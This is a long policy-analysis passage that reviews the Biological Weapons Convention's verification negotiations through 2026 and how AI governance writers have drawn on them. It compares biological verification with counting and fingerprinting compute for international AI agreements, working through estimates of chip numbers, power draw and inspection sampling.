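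Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, which appeared after the working group's December 2025 session, still described information on the American plans as sparse. Guthrie's daily accounts of the next two sessions, in February and August 2026, mention no American proposal for an AI verification system. When the August session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

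Fluegel may still have been right that there was an opening. By February all the delegations, including the American one, accepted that a new group should work on verification. That concession is more useful than the speech, although American diplomats questioned whether the group's results should be legally binding.

### What AI could and could not check

An AI system could read the members' annual reports in every language and compare them with scientific papers, patents, budgets, purchasing notices and trade records. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that it could flag a laboratory that suddenly changes what it buys or stops publishing. Human analysts would then decide whether to ask the government for an explanation. AI could also help inspectors use satellite images to plan visits, and help companies that sell custom DNA spot dangerous sequences that are not on any list.

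Iraq's imports of growth media show how useful this might be and what its limits would be. A program with the right records would have flagged at once that Iraq was buying far more than its hospitals could use. But UNSCOM got some of those records only by asking foreign governments, and inspectors would still have needed access to Iraq to test its officials' explanations.

The available data are also thin and uneven. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 of the 189 members submitted annual reports in the latest count, and 74 of those restricted access, leaving 39 public reports. Member governments can read the restricted reports, so a system run on their behalf would have more data than one built by outsiders, but it would still have no reports from the other 76 members. It would also tend to flag mostly open countries, which publish plenty of data, and overlook closed or poor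 ones. A government that expected the system to use its records could plant false ones.

More capable models would analyse these records better, but they could not find a purpose that nobody had written down. Many of Biopreparat's own scientists thought their work was defensive, and their papers and purchases would probably not have revealed more than they knew. A system that scanned thousands of laboratories would also produce many false alarms, for the same reason that inspectors would. Georgetown Security Studies Review therefore proposes that governments treat its results as leads, with a written explanation and time to reply, followed if necessary by consultations under Article V. This is sensible, but it ends in the same consultations that failed to settle the dispute over Sverdlovsk.

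Governments would also have to agree on who runs the system. Many would distrust one owned by the United States or a single company, however accurate it was. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting with a voluntary one-year trial that uses only public data and the reports members already submit. The trial would be cheap and would show whether the software produces questions worth asking.

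### The negotiations from December 2025 to December 2026

The working group missed its target of finishing in 2025. Its seventh session ended on 12 December without a final report and with only about half of the draft agreed. CBW Events describes a repetitive week in which Iran kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions. The members' annual meeting, which began three days after the session ended, needed less time than scheduled, so delegates used the spare days to continue negotiating the report. They also moved a week of talks from August to February.

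Progress was faster in 2026. The share of the text that delegates had agreed on, formally or informally, rose from about 60 to 75 per cent during the February session and reached 93.5 per cent by the end of August. These figures make agreement look closer than it was, because the delegates had left the hardest passages until last and everything they had accepted remained provisional until they approved the whole report.

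In August a Dutch diplomat proposed a compromise after delegations had argued over how to describe the subjects the new verification group should discuss. The Dutch text followed the structure of Article I, listing prohibited activities, then germs and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. According to the United Nations transcript, the diplomat said the text was deliberately not too prescriptive about what the experts should discuss. Nobody objected, and the compromise settled most of the remaining text on verification by leaving the difficult choices to the new group.

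Countries disagreed more over export controls. Some importing countries still wanted a way to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, and exporting countries still insisted on deciding for themselves what to sell. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this probably the most challenging issue before the group, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes it as deeply contested. The same dispute divided the Ad Hoc Group 25 years earlier.

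Guthrie thought the great majority of delegations supported the package and a few were holding it up. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States was also sometimes alone in its position, for instance when it opposed contributions to the cooperation fund from non-member donors such as the European Union.

On the last day of the August session, Bencini warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and that members would be back where they were in 2021. According to CBW Events, some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could demand concessions on technology in return for better checks. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it could support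 investigations of attacks but not searches for secret production. Even those investigations are in dispute, and in October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called on the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to review the mechanism for conducting them, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

The working group opened its tenth session, the last under its mandate, in Geneva on 7 December 2026. It had five days to finish the report. In a video address, Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on it. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that a path towards stronger verification was still under discussion.

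If the delegates succeed, the review conference can create the new verification group. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would consider inspections and remote methods, compulsory declarations, investigations, combinations of measures and a possible new organisation. VEREX examined much of this in 1992 and 1993, but the science has changed enough to justify examining it again. The new group would also work by consensus, and governments would still have to approve and carry out its recommendations.

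### Was the weak treaty a mistake?

This history gives some support to the view that governments should refuse a ban without verification. During the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, countries that wanted inspectors could refuse to disarm until others agreed to them. The United States gave up that leverage over biological weapons in 1969, when it renounced them unilaterally. Once the Biological Weapons Convention was in force, a member satisfied with it could block any addition without losing anything.

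But countries that hold out for inspectors may wait a long time for a treaty. The chemical weapons negotiators needed two more decades, and nobody knows whether a biological treaty with inspections would have come any sooner. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That is hard to prove, because many armies already doubted the weapons were useful and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. The legal benefit is clearer, because without the convention no treaty would have forbidden the Soviet Union to make and stockpile these weapons, and other governments would have had much weaker grounds for demanding that Russia shut the programme down in 1992.

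Nuclear safeguards are the best evidence that governments can improve weak verification later. Under the agreements of the 1970s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked material that governments had declared, at places they had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency was regularly inspecting. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gave inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. More than 140 states have since brought it into force.

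The United States and the Soviet Union went further with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests and originally had no on-site inspection. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site, and in 1990 they agreed on a protocol that allowed such measurements. However, only two governments had to agree, and they had already tried the method together.

The nuclear agency also had advantages that the biological convention lacked. It already employed inspectors who could learn from their failure in Iraq. Its board could decide by vote, and each state could then accept the Additional Protocol separately, so those that refused could not stop the rest. The biological convention was also shaken in the 1990s, when Russia and Iraq admitted to their programmes, but it had no permanent staff to propose a response, and any single member could block one.

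A first treaty can therefore be worth signing even if it lacks strong verification, but it needs an organisation that can learn from experience and a way for willing members to tighten the checks without waiting for everyone else. The drafters of the 1972 convention could have provided for both, even though they probably could not have designed good biological inspections.

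## What did AI policy writers take from the convention?

Writers on AI policy have mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention since at least 2020, usually in a sentence or two. Early on, they mostly listed it among the successes of arms control. The case for verifying compute developed separately and drew on nuclear treaties and the physical nature of chips. Later writers treated the convention's lack of inspectors as a warning, but they drew the general lesson that an AI agreement needs verification rather than the narrower one that inspectors should check compute.

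### A success with limits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asks how AI developers could support their promises with evidence that outsiders can check. Most of the report concerns companies, but an appendix discusses arms control between states. It lists biological weapons among arms control's successes, along with chemical weapons, land mines, blinding lasers and several others. But it also says that even the bans on chemical and biological weapons "have failed to rein in rogue regimes or terrorists", and gives Syria's use of chemical weapons as an example.

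This describes the biological ban poorly, because the ban's largest known violator was the Soviet Union, a superpower and a founding member. The appendix covers neither the Soviet programme nor the convention's lack of inspectors.

The paper also names four conditions that help arms control succeed. The line between permitted and forbidden weapons should be clear, the weapon should seem more horrible than useful, states should be able to confirm that others comply, and the agreement should need few participants. By these standards, the ban on biological weapons should have done badly. The line it draws depends on purpose, members had no reliable way to confirm compliance, and many countries could make the weapons. Its one advantage was that Western governments thought germ weapons had little military use.

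Later in the same appendix, Brundage and colleagues called computing hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second and is made from materials that others can count, track and inspect, whereas ideas, data, code and trained models can spread at almost no cost. Most later arguments for verifying compute start from this contrast. Brundage and colleagues based it on the properties of chips and did not connect it to the convention. They called the discussion exploratory and said it was unclear what hardware-based verification would look like. Their imagined example was a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons, which is very different from a limit on training runs.

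### Inspecting the chips in a weapon

In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) considered a narrower problem. If a treaty required a human to decide when a military drone fires, inspectors would have to find out whether the drone contains AI and what that AI can control.

The paper names three obstacles. The first is complexity, because machine learning produces software that even talented engineers may not be able to read. The second is invisibility, because AI runs without leaving obvious marks and has no standard set of ingredients that inspectors could look for. The third is secrecy, because governments and companies guard their algorithms from competitors.

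Biological weapons inspectors would be familiar with invisibility and secrecy, but complexity is a newer difficulty. Inspectors know what they have found once a laboratory identifies anthrax in a sample, but they might have a complete copy of an AI model and still not know what it would do. Mittelsteadt does not make these comparisons or discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, mainly to show that governments sometimes need decades to make the changes a treaty requires.

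One proposed remedy is to look for specialised AI chips in the drone's firing system. If the system contains no such chip and has no connection to parts that do, AI probably does not control it, and inspectors can conclude this without reading any code. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly. The check would show whether a finished weapon uses AI, but not how much compute went into training the model, which many later proposals set out to measure.

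Mittelsteadt also discusses how good verification has to be, quoting Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze considered verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Mittelsteadt adds that a system that fails this test can still reduce harm if a government considering a violation can't be sure it would go undetected. Supporters of the 2001 protocol defended it by that weaker standard, while the American negotiator Donald Mahley judged it by one closer to Nitze's. People who disagree about the standard will also disagree about whether an AI agreement is verifiable, even if they accept the same facts about chips.

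### Four ways to check military AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and asked which military uses of AI governments might be able to limit. Like Mittelsteadt, they saw software as the main difficulty, because a missile guided by AI may look exactly like one without it. They compared four possible responses.

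If governments allowed intrusive inspections of their weapons' software, they would expose military secrets, and they could still install different software on every weapon as soon as the inspectors left. Biological facilities pose a similar problem, but a software update is easier to repeat across a whole fleet.

Governments could instead restrict physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a weapon's size or range. If they feared swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones used AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because other states could observe a missile more easily than they could learn whether its warhead was nuclear. Such rules also forbid weapons nobody was worried about. In biology the harm would have been far greater, since a ban on large fermenters would have stopped the production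 of many medicines.

A third option is to regulate behaviour. Governments might agree, for example, on how close an unmanned warship may come to other vessels, and each could then watch the others' ships. But they could not observe an AI system that advised a rival's nuclear commanders, and a software update could change any system's behaviour.

Finally, governments could restrict compute, by controlling specialised AI chips or limiting large-scale use of compute. Scharre and Lamberth said the chips would have to be essential for the forbidden capability, and other states would have to be able to control or track them. They thought the concentration of chipmaking helped. In 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. But Scharre and Lamberth warned that AI might come to need less compute,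 and that China and the United States were building up their own chip industries. They did not say that compute was the best of the four options.

Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions" in an appendix, and in the main text they credit the success of several such bans to their clarity and completeness. They also argue that arms control can work without formal verification, as long as states can somehow tell whether their rivals are complying. They list the convention among the agreements without formal verification, and note that its members can take complaints to the UN Security Council.

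The convention is a poor example for this argument. Its members could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying, and the complaint procedure did not help them find out. The favourable rating is easier to defend if success means that most countries have refrained from making the weapons, although many may never have wanted any. But Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make the weapon do not ratify it. By the same reasoning, a ban has not succeeded if the largest producer ratifies it and secretly keeps making the weapon.

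Another of their findings fits the convention better. They think early rules on a new technology are more likely to last if they address what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details change unpredictably. The convention did this by banning purposes, although inspectors would have found intent the hardest thing to establish. In contrast, a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, gives inspectors something to measure but may become outdated when developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute.

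### A mistake about the convention

OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, such as crisis hotlines and the sharing of information about accidents. The published proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), state that the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all include mechanisms for third-party verification, but the biological convention has none. Its voluntary annual reports would have been a better example for the workshop, since they are themselves confidence-building measures.

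The mistake shows how little the argument for hardware depended on the convention at that time. In the next paragraph, Shoker and colleagues explain that efforts to detect the misuse of AI had concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. The strength of this explanation does not depend on whether the convention has inspectors. A correct account of the treaty would have helped them, because they could have cited it as an example of what happens when a dangerous activity is hard to monitor.

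They also doubted that controls on hardware would be enough. People can adapt an existing model, use one over the internet or download one for free, and better algorithms reduce the compute that developers need. The main American effort in 2023 was to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking materials, mostly to Russia and China. Such restrictions can keep chips out of a country, but Shoker and colleagues point out that they do not address what a government does with technology it already has. Verification would have to cover how governments use that technology.

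### Why nuclear treaties were the usual model

The more detailed proposals for verifying compute started from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, cited nuclear inspections as a precedent for monitoring chips. The nuclear model remained popular. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows wording on satellites and other remote surveillance from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the paper cites similar language in three later nuclear agreements.

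This preference for the nuclear example makes sense because designers of an inspection system can learn from decades of nuclear inspections, including their failures, whereas the biological protocol never came into use. Uranium is also a better parallel for chips than microbes are, because inspectors can track how much of it there is.

Some of these writers worked together, so their similar remarks about chips and software are not independent findings, and their agreement about hardware is weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage was an author of the 2020 report, the 2023 workshop proceedings and a long 2025 study of AI verification. Paul Scharre contributed to the 2020 report before writing with Megan Lamberth.

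### The Soviet programme as a warning

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues gave the convention much more attention in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), where it was one of five case studies alongside the nuclear inspectorate, the START treaties on nuclear missiles, the chemical inspectorate and an export control arrangement. They describe how the Soviet weapons programme stayed hidden until insiders defected. They argue that the convention failed to detect the programme because it had no robust verification and relied on self-reporting. Their first lesson for AI is that verification is essential.

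The lesson is reasonable, but the history is more complicated. Members only began their voluntary reports in 1987, so for most of the Soviet programme's life there was very little self-reporting to rely on. Inspectors would also have struggled to prove what the Soviet institutes were for.

Their nuclear case also weakens the contrast. Iran was subject to international nuclear inspections, yet an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then examined the sites and found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the case went to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In both countries, the decisive information first came from people outside the verification system. But in Iran's case the nuclear agency could test the allegation and issue a finding that other governments could act on, which nobody could do after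 the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that finding a violation may not be enough to stop it. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The other members suspended its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council.

Wasil and colleagues are less reliable on the events of 2001. They attribute the rejected draft to VEREX, the earlier group of experts, although it came from the Ad Hoc Group. In the case study, they say the United States rejected the draft because it would not verify compliance well enough, but in the lessons for AI, they say the reason was that inspections might reveal proprietary information.

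Mahley objected both that the draft's checks were too weak and that they threatened companies' secrets, but these objections suggest different remedies. If the draft failed because its checks were too weak, AI negotiators should ask for stronger ones. If it failed because companies feared for their secrets, stronger checks would make an AI agreement harder to reach, unless inspectors could get answers without seeing the secrets. Wasil and colleagues draw the lesson about secrecy and recommend looking for verification methods that protect sensitive information.

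They make little use of the convention's other problems. They suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing the technology's benefits, as the nuclear and chemical bodies do, but don't mention that a similar promise in the biological convention, Article X, became a lasting source of conflict. Wasil and colleagues also warn that decisions by consensus can lead to gridlock. Their example is the export control arrangement, though the biological negotiations would have illustrated the point at least as well.

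AI policy writers propose on-site inspections, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring for AI. Inspectors might need access to code as well as to data centres, and special hardware might alert an international authority when somebody ran unauthorised code. Compute is important in this plan, but the writers cite the convention's history to support the more general point that an agreement needs checks of some kind.

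### Why count compute?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue more directly for compute in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They want governments to be able to account for all large-scale use of it, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They conclude that inspectors could account for compute less intrusively than for electricity, data or algorithms, which AI also needs. Electricity has so many uses that inspectors would have to look into a great deal of unrelated activity, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

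This reasoning compares the inputs to AI with one another, so it does not depend on the convention. The paper also uses an International Atomic Energy Agency framework as the starting point for its own, which divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish both that the declared uses of compute are described truthfully and follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses.

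This division helps explain what the composite text of 2001 lacked. Its declarations and visits dealt weakly with the first task and did much less for the second, because so many lawful facilities would have gone undeclared. An AI agreement could do better if large data centres are few and conspicuous enough for governments to list nearly all of them. Finding out whether they are requires evidence about the AI industry, which the history of biological weapons does not provide.

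Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small-scale uses of compute. This omission matters for an agreement that restricts research into more advanced AI, the subject of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The paper argues that such research would be harder to detect than the activities that earlier agreements restricted, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable footprint and research needs relatively few chips. It therefore suggests protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff and following published research. VEREX considered some of the same methods for biology.

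### The convention as encouragement

Campaigners, by contrast, have used the convention to argue that an agreement on AI is possible. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its organisers point out that the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they accepted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. They see this as proof that countries can cooperate despite deep distrust.

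The convention proves that rivals can negotiate and sign a ban, but given the Soviet programme, it is much weaker evidence that they will keep one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the better precedent, because it included inspections and most of its members have stayed without nuclear weapons.

Circumstances in 1972 were also unusually favourable, because the United States lost little by signing. Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value most influences whether states want to restrict it, and report that armed forces see AI as potentially "game-changing". They also think the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons benefited from taboos against poison that go back thousands of years, a history that AI lacks.

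The precedent is more encouraging for narrow red lines. Governments might readily promise never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, because few commanders would want to give up that decision. They would sacrifice much more by promising not to build the most capable models, and would have more reason to break that promise.

### The argument from biology to compute

The convention's history can be used to argue for verifying compute, but the argument has several steps that rest on different evidence. The table lists every step and shows how far the protocol's collapse in 2001 supports each one.

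| | Step | Support from the collapse in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival states need to be able to check an agreement that limits dangerous AI. | Little |
| 2 | Inspectors cannot check things that are small, dual use and easy to copy. | Partial |
| 3 | AI algorithms and knowledge are small, dual use and easy to copy. | None |
| 4 | Large-scale compute is different. | None |
| 5 | Governments should therefore verify compute. | Depends on the other steps |

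Brundage and colleagues came closest to making steps 3 and 4 of the argument in 2020, and Shoker and colleagues briefly drew the same contrast in 2023. Mittelsteadt insisted that verification was necessary, while Scharre and Lamberth thought informal observation could sometimes replace it. None of them stated the whole argument or used the events of 2001 to support it. Among the later writers, Wasil and colleagues used the convention to defend the first step, and Baker and colleagues argued for verifying compute on other grounds.

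The collapse of the verification talks in 2001 is weak evidence that a treaty needs checks, because the convention survived and has kept gaining members without inspectors. The Soviet programme is better evidence, because it shows that a powerful member could exploit a ban that had no checks. The chemical weapons negotiations are better evidence still, because governments insisted on inspectors before giving up weapons they valued, and many governments now value AI.

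The convention's history supports the claim that small, dual-use and copyable things are hard to check with the powers governments will normally grant inspectors, but not the stronger claim that inspectors cannot check them. American officials took roughly the stronger view of biology in 2001, but other governments still wanted the protocol, and UN inspectors had already exposed a secret programme in Iraq. The 2001 talks only partly support even the weaker claim, because they also had political troubles unrelated to inspection.

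Evidence about algorithms has to come from computing. People can easily copy code and model weights, as Brundage and colleagues noted, but some AI knowledge may be harder to spread because it depends on the experience of particular teams, as some knowledge in biology does.

Unlike microbes, compute is bulky and cannot be copied, but like them it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Shavit observes that training a model for a beneficial purpose requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that an observer cannot easily tell the two apart. Someone who counted every chip in a data centre would know how much computing its owner could do, but not what the owner was using it for.

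The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the table leaves out. The first is that governments will let inspectors in and give them accurate records. Inspectors who struggle with small, copyable things may also fail with large, countable ones if a government refuses them entry or falsifies its records. The second is that limiting compute limits the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that governments could confirm that a developer had trained a model with less than a given amount of compute and still not know whether the rule had prevented any harm.

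## Is compute easier to verify than biology?

Inspectors could find and count large amounts of compute far more easily than biological production, but they would have nearly as much trouble working out what the compute was for. This matters less if an agreement limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, because inspectors would have a quantity to check. If it instead forbids training for harmful purposes, they would have much the same problem at a data centre as UN inspectors had at an Iraqi brewery, where the equipment could also have been used to make biological weapons.

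### Missiles, microbes and chips

Governments have managed to limit some dual-use weapons and failed to limit others. To explain the difference, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rated each on two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when a technology's uses are hard to distinguish, but if it is also highly integrated, inspections may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, so their hosts want to show them less. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

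In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. Soviet missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets at the time, because the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for both. The Americans asked for extensive inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first missile limits.

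Biology moved in the opposite direction. Vaynman and Volpe put it in the dead zone from 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began to spread it through the economy. They also put drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and, from 1970, space technology there. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement they found for these five technologies, and they count it in favour of their theory because of its verification problems. That reading is convenient, since the theory did not predict the agreement, and five technologies are a small sample. But the theory does fit the protocol's troubles, because visitors would have had to see a great deal to learn anything, and companies and defence laboratories had many secrets to protect.

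Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because any sign of military purpose would lie deep in a system's code, which states would refuse to show. They did not rate chips, because their study excluded components such as microprocessors that are not weapons in themselves. They do note that most of the technologies they excluded would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their framework to the compute behind the most advanced models and finds that it "sits uneasily between the cases" of missiles and biology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large, fixed installation, like a missile silo. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, so anyone monitoring one training run could learn a good deal about the cluster's other work.

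Satellites may be the closest precedent. They were expensive, few countries could launch them, and rivals could track them. The United States and the Soviet Union still failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm that it was not a weapon. Each side could count the other's spacecraft, but this helped little because the ban depended on what the spacecraft were for.

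A compute threshold avoids this difficulty, because exceeding the threshold is itself the violation. It also avoids the flaw in Russia's proposed limits on stocks of germs, because a small stock of chips can't be grown into a large one the way germs can.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

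Compute is detectable because the largest AI clusters contain tens of thousands of chips and use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Their buildings can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. An algorithm is much harder to withhold once it is published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up each chip's speed. Very few companies can supply it. In early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, ASML, produced.

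The table's ratings for compute, data, algorithms and trained models come from Sastry and colleagues. The ratings for biology, which are not theirs, are based on the inspections in Iraq and the arguments over the protocol.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Weights | Biological production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low | Low: eight people in an old feed plant made toxin |
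| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low: anyone can buy fermenters |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low: microbes multiply |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High | Low: some 500 collections hold cultures |

Compute is easier to verify than biology, although inspectors in Iraq could trace one biological input, growth media, through its purchases. Chips should be easier to trace because they cost far more than growth media, and a government that cannot buy them will find it very hard to make its own.

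Compute is probably less excludable than the table suggests. Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, so a developer who cannot buy chips may still be able to remotely use ones located in another country. The cloud company can cut off such a customer, but only if it knows who the customer is. Supply may also become less concentrated, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

### The footprint of a training run

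In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Another order revoked it in January 2025, but the number is a useful example of a compute threshold.

The H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of that, or 4×10^14. The run then needs

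10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds.

A developer who wants to finish in ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs about 32,000 chips. A system of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which allows for some of the networking and cooling, the run would draw about 45 megawatts.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The faster chips in the table are three times as fast as an H100, which is the improvement Shavit allowed for over several years of progress. They would probably draw more than 1.4 kilowatts each, so their power figures are likely too low.

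| Training compute | Operations per second, per chip | Duration | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4×10^14 | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4×10^14 | 1 year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.2×10^15 | 90 days | 10,700 | 15 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.2×10^15 | 90 days | 107,000 | 150 megawatts |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4×10^14 | 90 days | 32 | 45 kilowatts |

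A developer needs far fewer chips if it runs them for longer or uses newer ones. The footprint of the largest runs grows only as long as developers increase compute faster than chips improve. The last row matters most for biological weapons. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A run of that size fits on four eight-chip systems in a single room, which would be about as easy to hide as a small laboratory.

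Even a 45-megawatt run would not stand out by itself. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres had capacities above 100 megawatts in 2023, and any of them could have held such a run. They also report that most AI compute goes into running finished models for customers, which gives a large data centre an innocent purpose, as making medicines did for Biopreparat's plants.

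Other governments could at least find the data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do this without the host's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect heat from the chips. Analysts can look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid or a sudden rise in chip imports. The host government could respond by building underground, placing the data centre inside a power plant, or pumping the heat into a large body of water. These measures would cost money and might leave traces of their own. According to Sastry and colleagues, as of early 2024 nobody had shown that an AI supercomputer could operate underground.

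Once inside a site, inspectors could count its chips and calculate the minimum time it would need for a large run, which they could not do from any biological inventory. A site with 3,000 chips, each running at 4×10^14 operations per second, would need more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 operations by itself. That limit holds until somebody brings in more chips.

### What inspectors would count

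Counting chips shows how much computing a site could do, but not how much was used to train any one model. Shavit's scheme is meant to supply the missing information. Every AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of part of its memory, which holds some of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

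Inspectors would choose chips at random from the register. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer would have to account for every fingerprint with a training record. To test whether the record was genuine, the two sides would repeat parts of the training on a separate computer that both trusted, so the inspectors would never take away the data or weights. A fingerprint that the developer could not match to a genuine record would be evidence of a hidden run.

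Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP. Shavit assumes the chips work at full speed, which makes the run harder to catch because it needs fewer of them. There is a 4 per cent chance that a chip chosen at random took part. Each chip saves a fingerprint only about once in ten days, so the chance that an inspected chip took part and holds a fingerprint from the past month is slightly lower, about 3.8 per cent. The probability that inspectors miss the run after examining *n* chips is therefore about 0.962^*n*, so examining 60 of the 100,000 chips in a year would give them a roughly 90 per cent chance of catching the developer.

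Shavit also estimated what it would take to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its completion. If ten million chips existed, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine roughly 232,000 a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 2001 protocol would have supported a similar number of staff, but they could have made no more than 120 visits a year.

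Random sampling works this well only if the register is complete and nobody has faked the fingerprints. Biological inspectors had no such register, and a swab detects only what is on a surface when they take it. A register of chips is plausible, but it would have gaps. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places governments might not be able to find.

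Inspectors' ability to repeat a training run may be a bigger advantage than their ability to count the compute it used. The data, settings and code largely determine the final weights, so inspectors who reran the training from a false record would probably not reproduce the fingerprint of those weights. When Iraqi officials "recreated" documents about their growth media, UNSCOM could only compare them with other documents and question the officials. However, repeating a training run does not give exactly the same result every time, so inspectors would have to distinguish small, innocent differences from signs of forgery. Shavit leaves the design of a reliable test as an open problem.

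### What the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal which models its owner trains or runs there, any more than finding a fermenter reveals what it produces. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run.

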